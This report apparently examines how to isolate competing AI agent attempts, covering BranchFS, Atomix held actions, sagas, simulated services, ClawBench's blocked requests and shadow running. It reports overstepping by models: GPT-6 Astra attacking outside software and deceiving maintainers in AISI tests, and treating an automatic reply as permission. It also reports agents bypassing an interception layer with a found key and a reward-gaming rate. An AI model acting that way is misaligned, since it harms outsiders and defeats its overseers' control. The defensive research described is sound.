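Linux already has several forms of copy-on-write, but Wang and Zheng argued at the Open Source Summit 2026 that they handle applying a copy's changes to the original badly. OverlayFS, which lays one folder over another, normally needs administrator rights, and copying its changes back with a standard tool misses the deletions. Btrfs and ZFS can make instant copies, but only on disks that use those formats, and neither has a suitable command for applying the changes to the original.

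Copy-on-write protects a database only if the database is a file in the copied folder. All candidates still share any separate database server, along with ports, online accounts and the network.

### Containers

A container gives a candidate its own files, its own running programs and usually its own ports, so each of the shop's three models could run a private database and a test website on port 3000. All the containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers take more work than worktrees, and Wang and Zheng consider a container for every attempt heavyweight because it needs a background service and administrator rights. Containers can also reach the internet unless the operator blocks it, and three containers with the same password can all log in to the same account.

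*Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecBuild, a system for getting unfamiliar software projects to run. SpecBuild plans two to five ways to install a project, and agents try them in parallel, each in its own container. As soon as one agent considers its environment ready, SpecBuild returns that environment and discards the rest.

In tests on 334 tasks from 40 projects, SpecBuild with GPT-5.5 produced a working environment for 58% of tasks, compared with 46% for the strongest existing system. It cut the average time from 27 to 21 minutes but raised the cost per task from $0.98 to $3.12.

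The first agent to report that it has finished wins the race, even if it has not succeeded. With GPT-5.5, SpecBuild returned an environment in 75% of tasks, so more than a fifth of the winners did not work. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, about a third of the winners did not work. Waiting for every attempt and comparing the results might have rescued some of these tasks, although the slower attempts may also have failed.

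Different approaches helped more than extra copies of the same agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single agent succeeded in 22% of tasks, five identical agents racing each other in 25%, and agents following different installation plans in 30%. Most of the gain came with the first three branches. This gives the shop some reason to try three different models before it tries one model three times. But SpecBuild ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's repeated answers very similar. If the identical agents also used that setting, the experiment understates what repetition can add.

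### Virtual machines and snapshots

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so it separates candidates more strongly than a container does. An operator can prepare one machine and save a snapshot of its disk, and sometimes of its memory. Every candidate then starts from a copy of that snapshot, with the same programs, windows and local data. Computer Agent Arena starts its two desktops from one image so that both candidates begin in the same state.

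Each running machine needs memory for its own operating system, and a full copy of its disk may take many gigabytes. Copy-on-write reduces the disk space needed. For example, heyito's *moo* is a tool for Apple computers whose developer claims that six machines based on a 20 GB disk take up only megabytes and start in under a second.

A snapshot also copies any logins on the machine. If the original was signed in to the shop's email account, all three copies are too, and restoring the snapshot does not recall any email a copy has already sent.

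| Method | Separate for each candidate | Still shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Tracked files and current branch | Git history and settings, the rest of the disk, databases, ports, logins, network | Installing packages again |
| Copy-on-write folder | All files in the folder | The rest of the disk, database servers, ports, logins, network | Space for changed files |
| Container | Files, running programs and usually ports | Kernel, online accounts, network | Setup, often with administrator rights |
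| Virtual machine | The whole simulated computer | Online accounts, network | Memory and disk space |

A copy-on-write folder with a test database is often enough for a coding task, but a task that uses a desktop or installs system software needs at least a container.

### How BranchFS works

Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, for agents that try several solutions and keep one. BranchFS gives each attempt a private view of the files. It is half of what they call a branch context in their February 2026 paper. The other half groups each attempt's processes so that the system can stop them together.

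Suppose the shop opens three branches of its code, called @fix-a, @fix-b and @fix-c. While they exist, BranchFS makes the original folder read-only, a rule Wang and Zheng call a frozen origin. The winning branch's changes therefore cannot conflict with newer work in that folder.

When an agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that branch's delta layer, an ordinary folder on disk. From then on, the agent reads and writes the copy. To find a file the agent has not changed, BranchFS searches the branch's own layer, then any branches above it, then the original folder. Copying whole files is simple but sometimes wasteful. Changing one byte of a 1 MB file copies the full megabyte, whereas Btrfs would copy about 4 KB.

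If the model in @fix-b deletes old.py, the file still exists in the original folder, so the search would find it there. BranchFS therefore records the deletion with a small marker file called a tombstone. When the search reaches a tombstone, BranchFS reports that the file does not exist.

To commit @fix-b, BranchFS collects its changed files and tombstones. It applies the deletions to the parent, the folder or branch from which @fix-b started, and then copies in the changed files. Finally, it raises a counter that invalidates the sibling branches, so an agent still working in @fix-a gets an error the next time it uses a file. Otherwise, @fix-a could later commit work based on outdated files and silently damage the winning repair. Discarding a branch deletes only its delta layer, so its siblings can continue.

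A branch can also have its own branches, each of which commits to its immediate parent. A model could try two versions of its repair this way and submit the better one for comparison with the other models' repairs.

Wang and Zheng found that creating a separate copy took 292 to 317 microseconds for folders of 100 to 10,000 files. Committing 1 KB of changes took 317 microseconds, 100 KB took 514 microseconds and 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. If the time keeps growing at that rate, committing the changes of a candidate that installed 300 MB of packages would take about 0.6 seconds.

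These speeds matter when an agent opens a branch at every reasoning step, but a person who spends ten minutes comparing repairs would not notice a one-second delay.

In its standard mode, BranchFS reads files at 19% of the normal speed. A faster mode reaches 82% but needs an administrator privilege, which gives up one of the system's advantages. BranchFS also doesn't force changes to disk until a branch commits. This is reasonable for a race that lasts minutes, but a power failure could destroy candidates that are waiting overnight for a reviewer.

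The separation between branches has gaps too. If the project contains a link to an absolute path outside the branch, an agent that follows the link reaches the real file. Each agent can also see the other branches as folders unless the operator confines it to its own branch, which Linux allows.

BranchFS handles only files, so a test server started by a losing agent could keep running after that agent's branch is gone. Wang and Zheng propose branch(), a new Linux system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel). It would create the branches and their processes in one step, and end the processes in the other branches when one commits. Combining existing Linux functions to do this leaves short gaps in which a program can start another that escapes the shutdown.

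The paper presented branch() only as a design, but by the Open Source Summit Wang and Zheng had a prototype that creates branches and ends the processes of the losing ones. The prototype does not yet stop one candidate from interfering with another's processes, so a faulty agent could shut down another agent's tests.

### Letting a person choose the branch

In Wang and Zheng's design, the first branch to commit wins by default, because the controlling program cannot predict which attempt will succeed and keeping a single winner avoids merging. A reviewer who wants to compare the attempts needs a different rule.

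Wang and Zheng's Python library, BranchContext, offers other patterns. BestOfN runs a set number of attempts, scores each one and commits the one with the highest score. In their example, the score comes from running tests. Tournament compares attempts in pairs and eliminates the loser each time, so ten attempts need nine comparisons.

The shop could replace the scoring function with one that shows the attempts to a staff member and waits for an answer. The agents would have to finish without committing anything themselves, and their processes would have to stop so the files could not change during the review. The staff member could then open the three branches as folders, run each repair and choose one. The function would give the chosen branch the highest score, and BranchContext would commit it and discard the others. The shop would also need an option to discard all three, because otherwise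 BranchContext would commit the highest-scoring branch even if every repair were bad.

The original code stays frozen until a person picks a winner, so if the staff member chooses the next morning, nobody can edit it overnight. The shop could run the comparison on a separate copy and keep working on the original, but it might then have to merge the winning agent's changes with newer edits.

### Effects that remain after a branch is gone

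Wang and Zheng state that discarding a branch does not undo its effects on the network, on devices or on other programs it communicated with. If the model in @fix-c tested its repair by sending a real $40 refund, deleting the branch would remove the code, but the customer would keep the money. Wang and Zheng propose holding such actions until a branch commits and dropping them if it does not, but they have not yet built this.

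## Holding external actions until the choice

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, a layer between agents and their tools. When an agent asks to send an email, Atomix records the request but doesn't send the email until somebody has decided whether that candidate wins. Wang and Zheng have only proposed this approach.

The operator holds actions on outside services until the choice because it cannot copy those services. The shop can make three copies of its code and delete two, but it cannot copy a customer's inbox or the payment provider's accounts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. An operator can always remove knowledge by cutting the agent's working text back to an earlier point, but can undo only some of the changes.

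A layer can intercept a model's actions because the model only writes a tool call, such as a request to run `send_email` with an address and some text, and ordinary software carries it out. Atomix places an adapter, a short piece of code, in front of each tool. The adapter identifies the resource that the call touches, such as one customer's order, and the kind of effect the call has. It also attaches an identifier so that a retry does not repeat the action. Atomix then either runs the tool or keeps the candidate's request as a staged effect, an action recorded but not yet carried out. Each adapter needs about 17 lines of declarations, and the tools themselves do not change.

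### Bufferable, reversible and irreversible effects

Atomix handles an effect according to whether it can wait and whether anything can undo it.

A bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file or a value in memory, can wait because nothing outside the run needs it yet. Atomix stores the change, reports to the agent that it has done so, and applies it only if the candidate wins.

A reversible effect runs immediately. Reversible effects include database changes and refundable purchases, even those with a cancellation fee. If the candidate loses, Atomix carries out a compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking.

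An irreversible effect is one that no later action can undo, such as an email that somebody has read. When a tool call would have such an effect, Atomix holds the call, returns a queued status to the agent, and runs the tool only when the candidate's transaction commits.

The refund example, with two small steps added, contains all three.

| Tool call | Class | During the run | If the candidate wins | If it loses |
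|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | None (only reads) | Runs | Nothing more to do | Nothing to undo |
| Save a note for staff in a local file | Bufferable | Waits | Atomix saves the note | Atomix drops the note |
| Mark the order "refund pending" | Reversible | Runs | The mark stays | Atomix restores the old status |
| Refund $40 | Irreversible | Waits | Atomix requests the payment | Atomix drops the request |
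| Email the customer | Irreversible | Waits | Atomix sends the email | Atomix drops the email |

The refund is the hardest of these to classify, but the shop should treat it as irreversible. Although the shop could charge the customer's card again, the customer would see the money arrive and leave. Atomix also has an optional class for payment services that recognise repeated requests by their identifier, and it runs those calls immediately. That suits a single agent that retries after a lost reply, but in a comparison run, three candidates with different identifiers would still pay $120. If they shared an identifier, the staff member would again lose control of the amount.

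When one candidate marks the order, the change takes effect immediately on a record that all three candidates read, so they can interfere with one another. Giving each candidate its own test database avoids this, much as BranchFS does for files. Holding is best reserved for actions on systems that the shop cannot copy.

### From begin to commit

Atomix groups each candidate's reads and effects into a separate transaction, a set of operations that should take effect together or not at all. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, later commits the winner's transaction and aborts, or discards, the others.

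Suppose models A, B and C attempt the refund.

1. **Begin.** Atomix opens a transaction for each model and gives its work an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of events. For simplicity, say that A has epoch 1, B has 2 and C has 3.
2. **Record.** When B looks up the order, Atomix notes which version of the order B saw. When B asks for the refund and the email, Atomix stages both.
3. **Seal.** Once B's last call has returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction. B can add nothing more, and if a late call arrives anyway, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.
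4. **Commit or abort.** Atomix releases the staged effects of the chosen candidate. For the others it drops the staged effects and runs any compensations, starting with the most recent.

Sealing is important when a person makes the choice because it guarantees that the staff member has seen B's full list of staged effects and that B cannot add a second refund afterwards.

Atomix commits a sealed transaction only when no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. To check this, it keeps a number called a frontier for each resource, which records how far the work on that resource has settled. Transaction T may commit only if

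frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

Here R(T) is everything that T read or might change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among those operations. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to e only after every transaction with an epoch below e that touches r has committed or aborted.

If the staff member picks B, Atomix cannot commit it yet, because A has an earlier epoch and touches the same order. The orchestrator first aborts A and, when candidates compete, also aborts C before it moves the frontier. The order's frontier can then reach 2, which satisfies the rule for B. Atomix next checks whether another transaction has changed the order since B read it. If one has, Atomix aborts B and schedules a retry, which would produce an attempt that nobody has reviewed. Otherwise, it requests the refund and sends the email in the sequence B issued them.

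While the staff member is deciding, no later transaction on that order can commit. This is less restrictive than BranchFS's frozen folder, because the shop can still process every other order.

The rule works only if the orchestrator raises each frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised a frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when they never raised it, all 200 waited indefinitely.

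Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid actions, but it committed none after the researchers added a separate check before each commit. In a comparison run, the person choosing the winner and any such checks have to catch invalid actions.

### Sagas and the limits of undoing

An older approach lets every action run and undoes it later if needed. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 and called it a "saga". A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensation, an action that reverses it. If the job fails after booking a flight, a hotel and a car, the system cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight. Atomix uses the same method for its reversible effects.

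Compensation gets more expensive with each candidate. Suppose five agents each reserve a room that costs $20 to cancel. Canceling four of the rooms costs $80, and until then the hotel has four fewer rooms to sell. The hotel also sees all five bookings. If it emails guests automatically, it sends five messages that canceling can't undo. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this temporary visibility so that they can work with services they cannot modify.

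Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard. They count an action as fully restorable only if somebody recorded the complete earlier state, whoever acted can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A cancelled hotel booking fails the last condition. They would class it as compensable, but only if the remaining cost is known and acceptable.

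Their experiments also show that undoing one change can destroy another. In each of four test files, an agent made an edit, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's change in all four files, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it in all four. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a simple check would have reported a successful recovery.

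Competing candidates are especially exposed to this because they change the same things. If A marks an order, B changes the mark, and B wins, restoring the value from before A's change would also erase B's work.

Compensations can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues made them fail at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 transactions left some effects behind. Atomix reported all 43 correctly, so an operator could have followed them up. In a similar test with its reporting switched off, Atomix wrongly marked 36 unclean transactions as clean.

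A system can avoid most of these problems by holding the reversible actions too. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a runtime, which applies file changes to a private copy and places every outward-facing action in an outbox. Each entry lists the action's destination, its content, the permission it needs and the earlier results it uses. In the hotel example, all five bookings would wait in the outbox and four would never be made.

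Holding external actions until the choice seems the better default for a comparison run, and it also gives the reviewer useful information. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message. The message might look harmless on screen, but its outbox entry shows that it derives from a file containing a secret.

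### How well holding works in tests

In the email test from the first section, Atomix stopped every invalid message and delivered every valid one. Mohammadi and colleagues used a real message sink that could not delete anything it received. They tried five reasons for cancelling a message, with 100 trials each: a tool failed, the plan lost to another, the agent had read outdated information, a final check rejected the action, or the run timed out. No invalid message leaked in the 500 trials, so the true leak rate is probably below 0.74%.

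Sagas were the clean-up method that let most of the messages through. Checkpoint replay, which saves the agent's state and reruns its work after a fault, leaked 200 messages, all because the rerun sent the email again after a tool failure or timeout. Two other methods leaked nothing, but only with about 30 or 50 lines of special code for the email tool. The result supports holding messages in general more than it supports Atomix in particular, though Atomix takes less work to set up.

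Another test, closer to a comparison run, started 2, 4, 8 or 16 competing branches, kept one, and checked whether the others had left anything in memory, files, database rows or a mailbox. With Atomix, they left nothing in any of the four places across 200 trials at each number of branches.

With methods that protected only the database, every losing branch still sent an email. The totals were 200, 600, 1,400 and 3,000 emails for 2, 4, 8 and 16 branches, or 200 × (K − 1) for K branches. The shop has the same excess of n − 1 emails when each of its n models sends its own. Atomix's own work took about one millisecond with 16 branches. This was a controlled benchmark, without real agents competing or a person taking an hour to choose the winner.

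Mohammadi and colleagues also tested Atomix on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 retail tasks while the test software gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Some calls failed before the tool acted, and others failed after it acted but before the agent received the reply, in which case a retry could pay a refund twice. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished clean-up.

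| Method | Clean success with 30% faults |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% |
| Six other methods, including sagas and no protection | 0–7% |

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by one task here, 17 to 16. A larger comparison, with 114 runs and 10% faults, gave 59% and 54%, which is also too close to separate them. Replay therefore recovers from faults about as well as Atomix, but it can send an email twice.

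The fault rate is a stress setting, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. In a variant where about 12% of calls failed, in bursts, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 60% of tasks with no protection and 67% with Atomix. Real outages often come in bursts, so the benefit in ordinary use may be closer to this 7-point gain.

Good recovery mainly makes a comparison run fairer. Without it, a model with the better plan could lose because one reply went missing.

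### Wrong labels and ways around the layer

Atomix relies on the class that an adapter declares. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out, including every message from a losing plan. The gate in *SPECMEM* also depends on declared labels. An alternative gate based on the system's confidence in its guess still let some wrong calls through.

Correct labels are hard to produce. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They labelled 203 of the tools as having some effect, and 115 of those as irreversible. Their labels differed from the tool makers' hints for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Nobody has established which side is right, and Waghmare and Sufi wrote their draft with AI assistance, so this is not an error rate. The disagreement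 still shows that a shop cannot simply copy a tool's hints into its adapters.

One label may not fit every use of a tool. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An adapter that labels "close tab" as reversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

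The sensible default is to treat an unknown tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does. If the tool is actually reversible, the agent waits unnecessarily, but no customer gets an email by mistake. Similarly, when Atomix records which resources a call touches, too broad a description only slows other work, but descriptions that were too narrow allowed 66 conflicts in 200 trials.

An agent can also bypass Atomix, which handles only the calls that pass through its adapters. Suppose a model has a shell and finds the payment provider's key in the project's .env file. It can write a short script that requests the refund directly, and Atomix will have no refund to hold. This can happen without any harmful intent, since programming agents normally use scripts to test their work. The shop should therefore keep the real key in the refund adapter, where the candidates cannot read it,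 and block their direct connections to the provider.

Cordon closes some of these gaps. It runs commands without network access by default, and if a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the tool or records the call as a violation. It also checks what a command did, not just its name. In one test, a routine-looking helper command tried to add a line to the computer's SSH settings, which control remote logins. Cordon had staged the write, so it could block the change before it reached the real settings.

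Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 workflows of this kind, while defences modelled on existing products stopped it in time in 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that Cordon addresses, so the gap might be smaller on tasks that others chose.

### Placeholder acknowledgements

An agent needs a response before it can continue, so when Atomix holds a call, it returns a placeholder acknowledgement confirming only that the request is queued. This is usually enough for an email, because the agent would rarely learn more from the mail server's immediate reply. But a payment provider's reply can change what the agent should do next. For example, the provider might reject a refund because the card has expired, or return a reference number that the agent should include in its email to the customer.

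Suppose the provider would reject this refund. If the models saw the rejection, model A would offer store credit, while model B would tell the customer that the money was on its way. With a placeholder, both models assume the refund succeeded and write similar emails, so the reviewer cannot see that A handles problems better. If the reviewer picks B, the provider rejects the refund after the choice. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times and then stops. But if B queued its email before the refund, the customer has already received a false promise.

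The staff member can therefore compare the candidates fairly only up to the first held action whose reply matters, because after that each model works from a guess about that reply. How often this changes the winner is unknown, because Atomix's tests count stray messages and completed tasks but don't measure what agents do after a placeholder.

Provisional replies are easier to handle in systems that use them to save time. *AOSpec* (2026) describes earlier systems that let an agent continue from a provisional result, which is verified afterwards. The real result normally arrives soon, and the system can discard any work that relied on a wrong guess. In a comparison run, the winner's real reply arrives only after the choice, and the losers' real replies never arrive.

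Pausing the agents is one way to avoid the guess. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) presents SpecAgent, in which a weak model makes lookups freely but stops before any action that changes something. A stronger model checks whether the progress so far is valid. The staff member could take the stronger model's place. All three agents would stop at the refund, the staff member would pick one, and only that agent would see the provider's real reply and write the email. The drawback is that the staff member couldn't compare the agents' emails, because only one would be written.

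Some services offer a better solution, called try-confirm-cancel. The service makes a temporary reservation, which the customer later confirms or cancels. An agent can then find out whether a room is actually available without buying it. Competing agents would still reserve several rooms for a time, and ordinary mail servers do not support the method.

For the refund, the easiest fix is probably to ask each model for two emails, one for a successful payment and one for a rejection. The staff member can compare the models on both, and the shop's software can send the right email once the provider has responded. A simulated provider could return a rejection on demand, but how realistic its replies were would depend on its design.

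### Leftovers from losing candidates

A brief search turned up no public report of a losing candidate leaving behind a real email, payment or booking. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a customer who receives two emails would probably report an ordinary fault, and a company has little reason to publish it. It could happen, for example, in CoArena's task of sending a meeting invitation.

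Research on undoing an agent's actions is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offer any form of rollback. Some of those 27 restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo a payment or another outside effect.

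Ding and colleagues treat the count of 27 as an estimate because, when a second person independently classified a sample of 236 works, the two coders agreed on rollback for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. Even a count several times higher would leave rollback far behind retrieval. The survey covers persistent memory, not comparison runs, so it does not show how many agent products hold their actions until someone approves them.

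An operator can check the external services' records for unintended actions. After the shop commits a winner, the payment provider's records should contain one refund for that order, and the mail server's log should contain one email. Any additional refund or email came from a losing candidate, a repeated release or an unrelated fault. Atomix's own log cannot replace this check, because an action that bypassed Atomix would appear only in the service's records.

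## Simulated, recorded and intercepted services

When an operator holds back a refund, the agent has to guess how the payment provider would have replied. The operator can reduce this guesswork by replacing the provider with a substitute, or by letting the agent use the real website until just before the final click.

| Method | What the agent sees | What it stops | What can still leak | How faithful it is |
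|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated service | A working imitation with its own test database | Every change to the real service | Anything the agent reaches by another route | Good only for the rules its builder copied |
| Recorded replies | Answers saved from an earlier session | All contact with the service | Private details in the recording | Exact until the agent does something new |
| Answering proxy | Prepared answers at the service's real addresses | Requests that match a rule | Unmatched requests, if the proxy forwards them | Depends on the prepared answers |
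| Read-only access | The real service as it is today | Anything the service classes as a change | Page views, logins, "read" marks | Exact for lookups, but the agent cannot finish the task |
| Blocked final request | The real website up to the submission | One known request | Everything before that request | Exact up to the block, unknown after it |

### Simulated services

Mohammadi and colleagues tried Atomix on tau-bench, a benchmark in which the agent's tools read and change a test database instead of a shop's real one. WebArena replaces whole websites with test versions. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 812 tasks on five sites that the evaluators host themselves.

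The shop could write a small program that stores one order and one customer and answers refund requests. Each candidate would get its own copy. The program could also reject a refund on demand, so that the staff member sees how each candidate handles the rejection.

Evaluators who own the database can check it automatically after each run, but these checks are sometimes wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. Five of the 23 WebArena runs had succeeded, including one in which the agent correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it does not show how often bad work passes. A shop that filters candidates automatically should look at some of the rejected ones, because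 a faulty check could remove the best attempt before anyone sees it.

A simulation can also be easier than the real thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure hacking skill. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the two models broke into it in every uninterrupted run, all without internet access. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no security staff and none of the cloud services that most real companies use. AISI's test put no outsider at risk, but these differences limit what it shows about a real company's defences.

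### Recorded replies and answering proxies

A recording is usually the simplest substitute for a live service. The Mind2Web benchmark stores pages from 137 websites and compares an agent's predicted actions with those in a recorded session. The agent never contacts the sites, so it cannot change anything on them.

However, a recording doesn't include pages behind links that nobody clicked while it was being made. If the shop replays the provider's response to a $40 refund, it has no response when a model requests a $35 refund. A model that finds a better route than the recorded one gets an error or the wrong page, and the reviewer may blame the model. Recordings work best for information that every candidate looks up the same way, such as the shop's refund policy.

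A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the network and can answer a request itself instead of passing it on. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes an example from July, in which developers tested whether changing a documentation page would get a programming agent to use a particular upgrade tool. Their proxy caught the agent's request for the page and returned an edited copy, leaving the live page unchanged. A tip recommending the tool had no effect in any run, but a warning that the agent's own plan would fail led it to use the tool in all five runs.

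Microsoft's sample rule contains little more than the address, the type of request and the file to return. The shop could write a similar rule that answers every refund request with "accepted" and a reference number. All three models would then get the same reply, which a live provider could not guarantee. The same method works for tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

Fixed answers don't reflect earlier requests, though. A model that requests the refund and then checks the order would find the refund still unpaid, and might reasonably request it again. The shop would need a simulated service with a database to avoid this. The proxy should also reject any request it has no rule for. If it forwards such requests, a model that uses a different address for the provider could issue a real refund.

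### Reading a live site

With read-only access, a model can see the customer's real order and today's prices but cannot change either. Some benchmarks use live websites similarly. In Online-Mind2Web, for example, agents look for information on 136 real sites. But live sites break, and Dong and colleagues found that 5 of the 23 failures they checked on AssistantBench, another open-web benchmark, came from broken tasks. Causes included search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block software.

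An agent can cause side effects just by reading. Opening an email usually marks it as read, so the staff member who should answer it may overlook it. It may also load a hidden image that notifies the sender. Some links take effect as soon as an agent opens them, such as a one-click unsubscribe link or a login link that works only once. A ticket site may reserve a seat for several minutes while an agent looks at the price, so three agents could reserve three seats.

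Drafts are riskier because they can have side effects before the agent submits anything. Many online editors save drafts to the server automatically, so a colleague who shares the document can read an unfinished reply to a customer, and three models working in the same draft can overwrite one another's work. A shop may also send a reminder about an abandoned basket.

Telling an agent not to change anything is therefore weak protection. The operator should give it an account or key that the service itself bars from making changes. The service will probably still log each visit, and the operator has to decide whether that matters.

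### How ClawBench blocks the final request

ClawBench lets agents go much further on real websites. It contains 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, including making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to face real forms, logins and defences against bots without placing real orders.

For each task, a person first goes through the whole process and identifies the request that would complete it, such as the message a browser sends when somebody clicks "Place order". The person notes the request's address, type and required fields. During the agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program check outgoing traffic. When a request matches these details, they save its contents and block it before it reaches the site. A model then judges the run by comparing the saved request and the recording of the run with the person's version.

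All other traffic goes through, including searches, logins and the data that sites collect about visitors. Zhang and colleagues describe the protection as "task-scoped" and do not claim that the browsing has no side effects. They left out tasks that a single blocked request could not make safe, such as uncontrolled changes to account settings and processes with several irreversible steps.

The extension blocked the final request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. But these runs do not test what happens when an agent takes a different route from the person. For example, an agent could ask for an appointment through the site's chat window, and that request would not match the one the person had marked.

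The best of the eight models on ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Anti-bot defences stopped many runs. Six of the models often reached the confirmation step but did not submit. ClawBench counts this as a failure, although a customer who wanted to check the order first might prefer it.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on about 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The judge is accurate enough to show a gap of this size, but a shop choosing between two similar attempts would still need to check both itself.

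These models are no longer the strongest. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra scored about 91% on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on virtual machines. This does not predict Astra's score on ClawBench, because live websites present other obstacles, but the best agents can probably now score above 33% there.

In a comparison run, the saved requests would show the reviewer exactly what each candidate was about to submit. But as with a held action, the reviewer would not learn how an agent responds when the site declines the card. Candidates also need separate accounts, or they will share one real shopping basket.

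### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new system receives copies of real requests while the current system continues to do the work. Suppose the shop's current model handles refunds and a newer model gets a copy of each request. The newer model proposes an amount and drafts an email. The shop records both for comparison and never sends the email. Unlike in an A/B test, customers deal only with the current model, so none of them depends on an unproven one.

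A shadow system still needs substitute tools, because with access to the live payment provider it would pay every customer a second time. It also needs each order's data as it was when the request arrived, before the current model paid the refund.

OpenAI has tested a version of this that uses past conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model wrote the next reply, which the researchers checked for misbehaviour. After the model's release, they measured the same misbehaviour in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

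The method predicted fairly well whether a problem would become more or less common. Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. Where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, versus 54% for the prompts. It did less well against the assumption that nothing would change, which it beat in only 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4.

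Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was that one way of gaming the training reward would appear 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two environments had matched perfectly. Old conversations were a reasonable stand-in for new ones, but the imitation of ChatGPT's working environment was less reliable. That weakness would probably matter more for the shop's agents, since they do most of their work through tools whose results keep changing.

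A shadow run also doesn't include the customer's reaction, because nobody outside the shop sees the new model's email. The run can show that the email is clearer, but not that it leads to fewer complaints.

### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

Simulation is most valuable for studying behaviour that is too dangerous to allow. A supply-chain attack harms a target by tampering with software the target relies on, so it can also harm everyone else who uses that software. After AISI saw a model attempt one against real people during tests with internet access, it built a simulation to find out how often models do this.

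Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models difficult security puzzles on a small simulated network and told them which parts they were allowed to attack. Another model wrote the reply to every command, including the replies of the outside programmers whom the tested model contacted. In the scenarios, earlier attempts appeared to have failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

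In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked outside software without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra deceived the software's maintainers and tried to get harmful code into it. Another model simulated the maintainers in text, so AISI could count the attacks without allowing a real one.

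The simulation also let AISI rerun the same scenarios with a single change. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but since some still occurred, the clearer instruction could not replace a sandbox.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The software always replied with the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval. Any operator who leaves agents unattended could make the same mistake. In the refund example, a model might ask whether it may refund $100 instead of $40 and receive a standard message to carry on. The automatic reply should refuse permission or stop the run until a person can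 answer.

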